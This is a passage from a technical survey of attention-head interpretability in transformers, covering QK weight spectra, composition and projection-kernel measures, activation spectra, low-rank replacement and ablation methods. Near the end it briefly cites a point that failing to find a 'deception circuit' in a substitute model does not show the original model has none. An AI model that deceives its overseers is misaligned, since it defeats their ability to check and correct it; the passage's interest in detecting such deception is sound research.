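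The two changes happened together, to within the spacing of the checkpoints, and the head's spectrum before them did not reliably predict what the head would become. The typical rotation score of the other heads fell only afterwards, over about a hundred times as much training. The profile in the table of seven models therefore forms after the circuit already works.

The study also tested whether a head needs a particular spectrum. It trained small two-layer models on sequences in which the next token usually follows a rule that differs for each sequence, so the model has to learn induction. Some runs penalized the antisymmetric part of W_QK, others penalized the sine term, and each setting had five random seeds.

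Every model learned the task, but the penalties delayed it. With learned position vectors, induction formed after 600 steps without a penalty and after 1,740 with the penalty on A. This was the longest delay, and the preregistered prediction was that there would be none. Rotary models took 940 steps without a penalty, about 1.4 times longer with the sine term suppressed, and 1.7 times longer with A suppressed. Rotary models with a nearly symmetric W_QK still had heads that attended to the previous token, because the sine term could still supply the direction.

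The result for learned positions does not fit the larger models well. The quick solution in the small models used A, but the previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have few complex eigenvalues and look more like matching. The study suggests that the symmetric solution is harder to find and that large models reach it because they train on about a thousand times more data. Nobody has tested the penalties on a model large enough to check this.

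### Measuring what a head reads from earlier heads

We can learn little from an induction head's QK matrix without knowing which earlier head feeds it, so we need a way to find such pairs. A later head can read an earlier head's output through its query, key or value. *formalizing composition* describes this as an overlap between the subspace the earlier head's matrix writes to and the subspace the later head's matrix reads from.

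The composition score, ‖W_2 W_1‖/(‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖), is about 0.036 for random matrices of the size used in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected for random matrices and report that most heads in their two-layer model compose less than random matrices would.

The highest possible score depends on the singular values of the two matrices. Perfectly aligned heads score 1 if each matrix has one nonzero singular value, but only 1/8 if each has 64 equal nonzero ones, even though the later head can read everything the earlier one writes.

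*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, proposes a measure that ignores singular values. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the earlier head writes to (the columns of W_O), and let U' do the same for the directions that the later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V reads. The projection kernel is

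‖U^T U'‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the angles between the two subspaces. It runs from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small and counts shared dimensions: two subspaces with ten axes in common and the rest perpendicular score 10. Random subspaces score 64²/768, or about 5.3.

The two measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. Suppose each head has one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1.

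| What the two heads have in common | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Random overlap | about 0.036 | about 5.3 |
| Only their strongest directions | 0.61 | 1 |
| Only the 63 weaker directions | 0.05 | 63 |

The composition score detects the second pair and barely detects the third, while the projection kernel scores the second pair below chance. Which measure is better depends on how the heads communicate. An inhibition head that sends a name mover one strong signal resembles the second pair. A previous-token head has to pass on which of 50,257 tokens came before, and that takes many directions. This may be why Merullo and colleagues, who looked for connections one singular direction at a time, found the inhibition signals but not the link from previous-token heads to induction heads.

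Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles, mostly from the indirect object task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Because 36 of the 144 heads count as known, a random ranking should score roughly 0.25.

| Later head reads through | Projection kernel | Composition score |
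|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The composition score is no better than chance for queries and values. The projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys but barely beats chance for values. Two general measures of matrix similarity did better than both for values (0.409 and 0.428). The projection kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

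A measure scores well on this test if it gives high ranks to pairs that include known heads, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate. Some connections that Wang and colleagues established by experiment have low projection kernels, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads. The random baseline also needs care, because projection kernels vary more widely than the formula for random subspaces predicts, even for the pairings that should carry the least information.

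A new finding from the projection kernel was that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads, which suggested that it receives information from many heads and passes it on. The researchers then found that it mostly attends to the current token, so it moves little information between positions. The residual stream already carries information from layer to layer, so it isn't clear what this head adds.

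## Spectra of activations compared with spectra of weights

On real text, a head receives only some of the vectors its weights could act on, so many researchers also decompose the activations they record while the model runs.

### Recording, centring, decomposing

The researcher runs the model on text and records a vector for each of n tokens. This vector can be a head's query, key or value, each of which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, or the 768 numbers that the head writes to the residual stream. The vectors form a table with one row per token. The researcher subtracts the average row from every row and computes the singular values or principal components of the result.

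The attention scores for a passage of L tokens form an L-by-L matrix, with one score for each pair of query and key. This matrix is the query matrix times the transposed key matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the head dimension, however long the passage is.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, did this for whole attention layers. They recorded 10 million vectors each of attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and left out the rare vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because a few of those can inflate the variance along one direction. In Llama-3.1 8B, the combined output of a layer's heads had an effective rank (computed with the entropy formula from unsquared singular values) of about 60 per cent of the model's 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual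 stream. For one layer's attention output, five fresh samples of 10 million tokens gave a mean effective rank of 2,523, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

The effective rank of activations depends much more on the kind of text than on the particular sample. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. The effective rank of the attention output hardly changed, at 2,356 on Chinese and 2,410 on code. On code, the attention output was therefore less concentrated than the residual stream, the reverse of the paper's main finding.

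Wang, Ge and colleagues also tried to separate the contribution of the weights from that of the text. Let z be the averaged values of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, let W_O be the layer's whole output matrix, and let e be a unit vector in the residual stream. With v = W_O^T e, the variance of the layer's output along e is

Var(e · W_O z) = ‖v‖² × Var(v · z / ‖v‖).

The first factor depends only on W_O, and the second is the variance of z in one direction. For the largest components, the output's spectrum followed the variance of z. The spectrum's decline among the smallest components came mainly from W_O. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also reports that W_O has an effective rank noticeably below 64 in some GPT-2 small heads.

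This split depends on an arbitrary choice, though. Replacing a head's W_V with N W_V and its W_O with W_O N^-1 leaves their product unchanged, and we can choose N so that the head's part of z varies equally in every direction. All the unevenness within that head would then be in W_O. Neither the spectrum of the output nor the overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to depends on N. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest this overlap as a reason for the low rank.

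### Dozens of components in the weights, a few in the scores

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compares the two kinds of spectrum for the heads of five models. The weight spectrum is that of W_QK. For the activation spectrum, Lee took 256 tokens from each of five books (Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith) and computed every head's 256-by-256 score matrix. Lee subtracted the mean of each row, which doesn't change the softmax output, and counted how many singular components are needed to reach 90 per cent of the matrix's sum of squares.

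| Model | Head dimension | Components for 90%, W_QK | Components for 90%, scores | Share of the top score component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 | 72% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 8 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 11 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 11 | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 66 | 10 | 46% |

These are medians over heads and texts. They are safer to quote than the totals, because Lee reports 5,888 heads in total but the counts listed for the five models add up to 2,928. The number of score components varied by at most one from book to book.

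Lee concludes that the weights are spectrally flat in every model and that all the concentration comes from language. The claim about the weights is too strong. A perfectly flat spectrum would need 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128. A random W_QK with GPT-2 small's dimensions would need about 50, so GPT-2's 49 is close to what untrained weights would give, but the other four models need only 52 to 59 per cent of their dimensions.

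Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, found even steeper weight spectra. W_QK reached 90 per cent with an average of 21 components out of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20 out of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70 out of 256 in Gemma 3 4B. In a few heads, including one in Gemma's first layer, W_QK was close to rank 1. So the gap between weights and scores is real, but its size varies a lot, and in some heads the weights already account for much of the reduction in dimension.

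The comparison is also rougher than it appears in the table. Lee's rows include scores for later tokens, which these models mask out, so about half of the entries never affect attention. In the four models with rotary encoding, the scores include the rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, but W_QK does not.

### How a full-rank matrix gives low-rank scores

A head whose W_QK is the identity on 64 dimensions of the residual stream and zero elsewhere has 64 singular values equal to 1. Suppose that, on some text, the part of every residual vector in those 64 dimensions is a u_1 + b u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are fixed perpendicular unit vectors and only a and b change from token to token. The score between positions i and j is then a_i a_j + b_i b_j, so the score matrix is a sum of two rank-one matrices and has rank at most 2, however long the passage. The head could respond just as strongly along the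 other 62 directions, but the residual vectors on this text have no component along them.

To make this general, let x be the residual vector at the querying position and y the one at the attended position. Suppose they are independent, with mean zero and covariance matrices C_q and C_k. The score s = x^T W_QK y has mean zero, and its variance is

E[s²] = E[x^T W_QK y y^T W_QK^T x] = tr(C_q W_QK C_k W_QK^T) = ‖C_q^(1/2) W_QK C_k^(1/2)‖².

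By independence, we can replace y y^T with its average, C_k. The rest uses the identity x^T B x = tr(B x x^T). C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The matrix C_q^(1/2) W_QK C_k^(1/2) is therefore W_QK weighted by how much the inputs vary in each direction, and the squares of its singular values sum to the variance of the score. If we centre the residual vectors of a passage and compute C_q and C_k from them, the singular values of the L-by-L score matrix (before division by the square root of the head dimension) are exactly L times those of the weighted matrix. The independence assumption holds here because the score matrix covers all pairs of positions, which is equivalent to drawing the two positions independently. The exact relation fails under rotary encoding.

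The weighting applies to both sides of the matrix, so the variance of the scores is more concentrated than the variance of the vectors that produce them. In the identity example, if the inputs have variance 9 along u_1 and 1 along u_2, the first direction holds 90 per cent of their variance. The weighted matrix then has singular values 9 and 1. Each component's share of the score variance is proportional to its squared singular value, so the first component holds 81/82, or about 99 per cent.

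| Singular values of W_QK | Inputs | Components for 90%, W_QK | Components for 90%, scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 ones | Equal variance in all 64 directions | 58 | 58 |
| 64 ones | Two directions, variances 9 and 1 | 58 | 1 |
| One 10, 63 ones | None along the strongest direction, equal in the rest | 48 | 57 |

In the last row the gap runs the other way, because the inputs never reach the matrix's strongest direction.

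Lee explains the gap by arguing that earlier layers and normalisation confine a passage's residual vectors to a few directions, and that these directions change with the passage, so the spare dimensions let one head serve many contexts. The measurements support the claim that each passage uses few directions, but they don't test whether the directions change, because Lee compared the number of components across books and not the components themselves. Pooling the queries and keys of many passages would test this. If the count stayed near ten, a fixed set of directions would be enough for all text. Some heads may well use a fixed set. The inhibition head that Franco and Crovella studied in GPT-2 small used the same six or so directions on most prompts, though all those prompts came from one task.

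### The mean as a component

Residual vectors do not have mean zero. Write x = μ_q + x' and y = μ_k + y', where μ_q and μ_k are the averages. The score becomes

μ_q^T W_QK μ_k + x'^T W_QK μ_k + μ_q^T W_QK y' + x'^T W_QK y'.

Softmax cancels the constant μ_q^T W_QK μ_k and the term x'^T W_QK μ_k because both are the same for every key. The term μ_q^T W_QK y' depends only on the key, so it makes every query favour the same tokens. Only x'^T W_QK y' depends on both the query and the key.

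Subtracting row means, as Lee does, is the same as subtracting the average key from every key and leaving the queries unchanged. It removes the constant and the query-only term but keeps the key-only term, which has identical rows and therefore rank 1. Suppose the key-only term has a standard deviation of 2 and the query-key term has a standard deviation of 1, spread evenly over 20 components. The key-only term then accounts for 4/5 of the variance, so the head seems to have one dominant direction even though its selective behaviour uses 20.

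A similar effect may explain why the top component holds 72 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small, where many heads favour the first token whatever the query is. Subtracting the column means as well would test this. The key-only term still affects attention, and a head that always attends to the first token may have little else, so it is better to report the spectrum with and without that term.

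A mean can distort weight spectra too. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) treated the QK matrix of each head in a layer as one data point and measured how many independent directions the heads occupy, as a percentage of the number of heads. They did this for their models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer.

| Model | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
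| Each head has its own keys and values | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| All heads share one set of keys and values | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Sharing keys gives the QK matrices a large common part. Without centring, that part appears as the top component and makes the heads look more redundant than they are. By contrast, the fall from 98.9 to 94.0 per cent is nearly all arithmetic, because centring 18 points removes one dimension and lowers the highest possible value to 17/18, or 94.4 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that heads with shared keys compensate by making their queries more different from each other. That is plausible, but the centred figure for those heads is still the lower of the two, and establishing the claim would require comparing the queries themselves.

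### Too little text

A table of n vectors has rank at most n, and at most n − 1 after centring. A head's centred outputs on 20 prompts, with one vector per prompt, therefore span at most 19 dimensions, and a low rank in such a table is not evidence about the head.

The bias persists well beyond that point. If n independent vectors vary equally in d directions, their participation ratio is about dn/(d + n). For d = 64, this gives 15 from 20 vectors, 32 from 64 and 51 from 256. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so n tokens of running text are usually equivalent to fewer than n independent vectors.

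Lee's passages are only 256 tokens long, but this explains little of the gap. Random inputs passed through a random W_QK with GPT-2 small's dimensions would give 256-by-256 score matrices with a participation ratio of about 38. This is lower than the 55 for W_QK itself, but still far more than the handful of components in real scores. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* also found that the effective rank of GPT-2's score matrices does not grow in proportion to passage length, though for long passages it could not, because the head dimension caps the rank at 64.

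### High variance and high effect

Components with little variance can strongly affect a model's output. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of two small models from rank 64 to rank 32. The top 32 components hold more than 95 per cent of the energy, yet on SmolLM2-135M only 15 per cent of the generated tokens matched those of the intact model. The KL divergence between the two models was 10.9. Below rank 15 the output was essentially random.

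Some of this damage comes from the design of the test. Qasim and colleagues truncated every head at the same time, and after one generated token differs, the rest of the text can diverge too. The energy figure also covers only the QK matrices, while the truncation affected the values as well. Even so, a KL divergence above 10 means that keeping 95 per cent of the energy was far from enough.

An attention head may need only one large score per row, and one large score adds little variance. Suppose that every token in a passage of 256 has one match with a score of 8, and that the other scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since e^8 is 2,981 and the other 255 exponentials add up to about 420, the match gets about 88 per cent of the attention. But it contributes only 8²/256 = 0.25 to the variance, a fifth of the total. A summary that keeps 80 per cent of the variance could leave out the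 match and describe only the other scores.

Variance is a better guide to what heads write. Wang, Ge and colleagues kept only the highest-variance components of the attention output in one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Using 39.1 per cent of the dimensions prevented 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by setting the whole output to zero. The same result required 95.3 per cent of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9 per cent for the residual stream.

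Another option is to choose directions by what they encode instead of by variance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a difference of query-key covariances that isolates the effect of the query and key agreeing on one chosen variable. The leading singular vectors of this difference span the directions that encode the variable in query space and key space. The derivation assumes that the keys carry none of the content the head copies, and the researcher must choose the variable in advance.

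### Waves that nobody put there

Principal components can also have a striking shape that doesn't reflect a mechanism. Neuroscientists often record signals that change smoothly over time, and the principal components of these signals often look like oscillations. Smooth signals that are shifted relative to one another produce wave-like components even when nothing oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss this result by Shinn, who called the components phantom oscillations.

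Four positions on a circle are enough to see why. Suppose a noisy signal has variance 1 at each position, covariance 0.5 between neighbours and covariance 0 between opposite positions. The covariance matrix has these eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2, which is a constant level;
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1, which are a single wave at two phases;
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.

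Once we remove the constant level, the top two components are waves. If we plot one against the other, the four positions lie around a circle. We assumed only that neighbouring positions resemble each other.

Shifts in time have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow the same bump-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i and a small delay or advance τ_i. For small shifts,

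a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z'(t).

The derivative z' has one peak and one trough, and it shows up as a second component although there is only one signal.

The same conditions arise in attention heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens writes a running average, which changes slowly along the text even if the values it averages are unrelated. The principal components of its output, plotted against position, should look like slow waves. A researcher who sees a wave or a circle in a plot of these components can repeat the analysis with the same attention weights but random vectors in place of the values. If the shape remains, it comes from the averaging.

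Dyer and Kording point out more generally that principal components depend only on the covariance. They illustrate this with three datasets that have the same components: a single Gaussian cloud, separate clusters, and the outline of a dinosaur. More specialised methods don't necessarily help. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotations in neural activity, can find them where there are none.

### Through the softmax

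The analysis so far concerns attention scores, but the head uses attention weights, which are the softmax of the scores. The attention-weight matrix can have a higher or lower rank than the score matrix. For an example where the rank rises, suppose there are three queries and three keys, each numbered 0 to 2, and the score between query i and key j is ij ln 2. The score matrix has rank 1. Exponentiating each entry gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 16). This matrix has determinant 6, so its rank is 3. Dividing each row by its sum gives the attention weights and does not change the rank.

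*Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* gives two score matrices that have the same singular values but produce different attention matrices. Both are for 100 tokens and have a single nonzero singular value, t = 2 ln 100, or about 9.2. The first has t in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Token 1 therefore puts 99 per cent of its attention on itself, while the other 99 tokens attend evenly to all 100. The resulting attention matrix has rank 2, with singular values of about 1.04 and 0.94. The second score matrix has t/100 in every entry, so every token attends evenly to all 100 tokens and the attention matrix has rank 1.

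Subtracting row means would give this pair different singular values, because the second matrix becomes zero, but it would not help with a slightly different pair. In the first matrix, only query 1 prefers key 1 to key 2, with scores of 6.5 and −6.5. In the second, all 100 queries share that preference at a tenth of the strength, with scores of 0.65 and −0.65. Both matrices have row means of zero and the same singular values, but the attention matrix has rank 2 for the first and rank 1 for the second.

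In a GPT-style model, the causal mask restricts each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. Each token's attention to itself is always positive, so the attention matrix is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal. It therefore has full rank L whatever the scores are, even if they are all zero. Its eigenvalues also depend on the order of the tokens. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 0 on the diagonal (zero elsewhere), the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are 1 and 0.5, but if we swap the 2 and the 0, they are 1 and 0.88.

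*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) gives an example of how much the mask can raise an attention matrix's effective rank. Its small trained models replace the usual attention score with one built from the states of simulated oscillators. The effective rank of the scores was between 2.3 and 9.6, depending on the number of oscillator dimensions (2 to 16). After masking and dividing each row by its sum, it was around 40. The scores have an exact rank of at most 17, and scaling the rows cannot raise it, so the mask must account for the increase. An effective rank of 40 in an attention matrix is therefore no evidence that the head distinguishes 40 kinds of match.

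Lee approached softmax from the other side and asked how much the attention weights change if we keep only the r largest components of a row-centred score matrix. The argument starts from a general fact about softmax: if no score changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most δ. Suppose also that no singular vector concentrates too heavily on one token, so that its largest squared entry is at most β/√L. Then, for every row,

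sum of absolute changes ≤ (β/√L) × (σ_(r+1) + σ_(r+2) + …).

With realistic numbers this bound is too loose to help. Lee measured median values of β between 2.5 and 5.6. At 256 tokens, a β of 2.5 allows one token to hold 16 per cent of a singular vector's squared length, compared with 0.4 per cent if it were spread evenly. If the row-centred scores have a root mean square of 1 and the cut removes 2 per cent of the variance, the discarded singular values add up to at least 36 and the bound is at least 5.7, but two sets of attention weights can never differ by more than 2.

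Lee's direct measurements are more useful. They give the sum of absolute changes in a row, and the ranges cover the five models.

| Components kept | Average row | Worst row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.90 to 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Half of each figure is the share of attention that moves to other tokens. Ten components hold at least 90 per cent of the variance in every model, but dropping the rest moves 16 to 23 per cent of the attention in an average row and 45 to 66 per cent in the worst row. Lee did not measure how this affects the head's output or the model's predictions.

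### Singular values of the attention weights

Some methods compute a spectrum from the attention weights instead of the scores, often to detect hallucinations. As with W_QK, transposing the attention matrix does not change its singular values, so they cannot show which of two tokens attends to the other. *Self-Attention as Transport* shows that this limit applies to the spectral features of three published hallucination detectors, LLM-Check, EigenTrack and LapEigvals.

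For GPT-style models this ambiguity is mostly harmless, since the mask blocks the reversed pattern. But singular values lose information about distance as well as direction. A head that always attends one token back and a head that always attends two tokens back have almost identical spectra, with nearly every singular value equal to 1.

The same paper's experiments also suggest caution about inferring behaviour from these spectra. Longer texts change the spectrum, and controlling for length lowered the detectors' AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one) by up to 0.28. The relationship also changed direction between benchmarks. Hallucinated answers were associated with attention concentrated on a few tokens in HaluEval, a general benchmark, but with unusually diffuse attention in MedHallu, a medical one. A user therefore needs labelled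 examples from the task at hand to know which pattern indicates hallucination.

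## Testing a reading by ablation and low-rank replacement

A token list or a steep spectrum can suggest what a head does. To test this, researchers change the model as it runs. For example, if a head uses only three directions, the model should behave the same when only those three remain, and differently when they are removed. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace these two requirements to Jacovi and Goldberg, who called them sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

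### Keeping only the directions that should matter

Low-rank replacement tests sufficiency. For a head's queries and keys it works as follows.

1. Choose a subspace. It can come from the weights, as the leading singular vectors of W_QK, or from data, by recording queries and keys on some text, subtracting their averages and taking the leading singular vectors of what remains. Write the chosen directions, perpendicular and of length 1, as the columns of a matrix U.
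2. Replace each query q with q' = μ_q + U U^T (q − μ_q), where μ_q is the average query. This keeps the average and the part of the deviation that lies in the subspace. Do the same for the keys.
3. Rerun the model with the new queries and keys, leaving everything else alone.
4. Compare attention patterns, predictions and loss with those of the intact model, and with a control that uses the same number of random directions.

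A subspace computed from recorded queries and keys depends on their relative scale, which is arbitrary. If the keys are much longer than the queries, the leading singular vectors of the pooled data describe almost only the keys. Directions taken from W_QK avoid this problem.

### The correct letter heads of Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried this on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Picking the right letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 per cent with letters.

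"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and first looks for components that directly raise the correct letter's logit. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect, and copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its logit.

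For each of these heads, they recorded the query at the last token and the keys at the four letters over 1,024 prompts. Three components, out of a head dimension of 128, held roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance. When they computed the attention to the letters from these three components alone, the model did as well as with the full queries and keys.

The number three probably reflects the test more than the head, because the test uses four letters and the averages of four groups of keys span at most three dimensions once we subtract their common mean. In the plot of one head's keys, the four groups sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The same head might well need nine dimensions for questions with ten options.

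Lieberum and colleagues then guessed that the three dimensions encode "n-th item in a list". This feature should not depend on how the list is written, so they tested the guess by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
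| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C, D | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Digits instead of letters | No useful test, since the intact model also did poorly |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but lay closer to their averages. This has a large effect after the softmax. Suppose the correct label scores 8 and the other three score 0, so the correct one gets 99.9 per cent of the attention among the four. If the query and key each lie half as far from their averages, the score falls to 2 and the share to 71 per cent.

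So "n-th item in a list" is part of the explanation, and another part seems specific to the letters A to D. The swapped prompts had different lengths, so the researchers could partly rule out a simpler rule based on token position. They warn that other components may compensate for a patched head, and note that they tested the heads only on multiple-choice questions.

Later work has applied the relabelling test to other models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced the choice of answer symbol to the attention layers in a narrow middle part of the network. A small set of heads then raises the symbol's probability. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes (linear classifiers that read a property from the residual stream) on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then reassigned the letters at random without moving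 the options.

Just after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option by its place in the list but not by its new letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later, which fits a head that looks up the chosen option's letter. The separation between list position and letter identity may depend on the model, though. Relabelling substantially changed the principal components at the label positions in Qwen, while those in Llama mostly followed the order of the list.

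### Familiar inputs and new ones

Lieberum and colleagues found that their explanation weakened when they changed the inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in a controlled setting in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to complete sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and a depth of at most 10. The second-layer head finds the most recent unmatched bracket by attending to the latest bracket at the current depth.

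They took the leading singular vectors of this head's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and reran the model keeping only those directions. Four dimensions were enough to match the original's predictions almost perfectly on new sequences whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On new structures, the original still made almost no errors, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, deeper than anything in training, even an eight-dimensional version failed on cases the original got right.

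The plots suggest a reason. One of the leading components encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in a shallow sequence. Finer distinctions between depths matter in a deep sequence, but they account for less of the variance.

Judging a model by a simplified version can also make it look better than it is. When the researchers replaced the head's attention with a version that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring key, the new model handled deep nesting slightly better than the original.

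The same gap appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When the queries and keys of one head were reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The worst case was a head that behaves like an induction head. Simplifying it lowered agreement to 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on the other languages when the model had to repeat an earlier word. Induction heads are hard to compress because they have to match whatever word comes up.

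Fitting the subspace on more varied text would probably close part of this gap, but it would not help with a feature that accounts for little variance and yet matters on rare inputs.

More recent work has replaced parts of the model with trained substitutes, mostly sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a whole MLP. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed limits on how far GPT-2's residual stream can drift from the original on adversarially chosen inputs, and also searches for inputs that cause large drift. Both the guaranteed limit and the drift found by the search grew in later layers. These substitutes are not attention heads, but the problem is the same as in the bracket models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that failing to find a "deception circuit" in a substitute model therefore does not show that the original has none.

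### Ways to remove a head

Ablation tests the other requirement. Researchers overwrite a head's output and measure how much worse the model does. The result depends on what they write in its place. Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit margin of the right answer on one prompt, 4 on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 5 on average.

| Method | New value | Change | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 0 | 1 |
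| Mean ablation (the average over many prompts) | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Resample ablation (the value from the partner prompt) | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 | −5 |

The last column uses a scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), on which 1 is the intact run, −1 is the partner's value and 0 is the midpoint between them. Values the head normally takes lie between −1 and 1. Zero ablation here falls well outside that range and changes the margin three times as much as a full swap of the two answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a formula in which zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation from prompt to prompt, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model least.

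The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads of Llama-3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered performance by about 41 per cent with zero ablation and 36 per cent with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent. But *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often barely separated the groups of heads it compared, so it is worth running both, which takes little compute.

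A simpler mistake is to ablate a slice of every head's output instead of the whole output of one head. GPT-2's software computes a layer's heads as one block, so zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers that the block returns has this effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and compared it with the correct method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model repeats a four-word sequence. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

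Huang's corrected experiment is a good model for the rest of the procedure. GPT-2 small gets 99.5 per cent of these sequences right, so accuracy can hardly show small changes, and Huang measured the log-probability of the right word instead. Ablating the five heads chosen on half of the data lowered this log-probability by 0.412 on the other half, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

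But the test did not find the induction mechanism. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they have no earlier heads to read from and can't be induction heads of the usual kind. The damage also wasn't clearly specific to copying. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on an arithmetic task by a wider margin than it did for random heads, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave p = 0.274. Huang therefore claims only that the effect replicates, not that the heads have a particular role.

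### When other heads make up for the loss

A head can matter even when removing it has little effect, because other heads can compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name mover heads that GPT-2 small uses on the indirect object task. The margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Eight backup heads, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already identified, compensated for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing them separately.

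If a model outputs the larger of two heads' contributions, and both equal 3, removing either head leaves the output unchanged, while removing both reduces it to zero. Self-repair of this kind may partly explain why zeroing 154 high-scoring heads left Llama-3.1 70B's noun-to-pronoun mapping intact in Elhelo and Geva's test, and why removing the antisymmetric part of a single head's QK matrix rarely hurts performance on ordinary text.

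Gong and colleagues therefore measure each remaining head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

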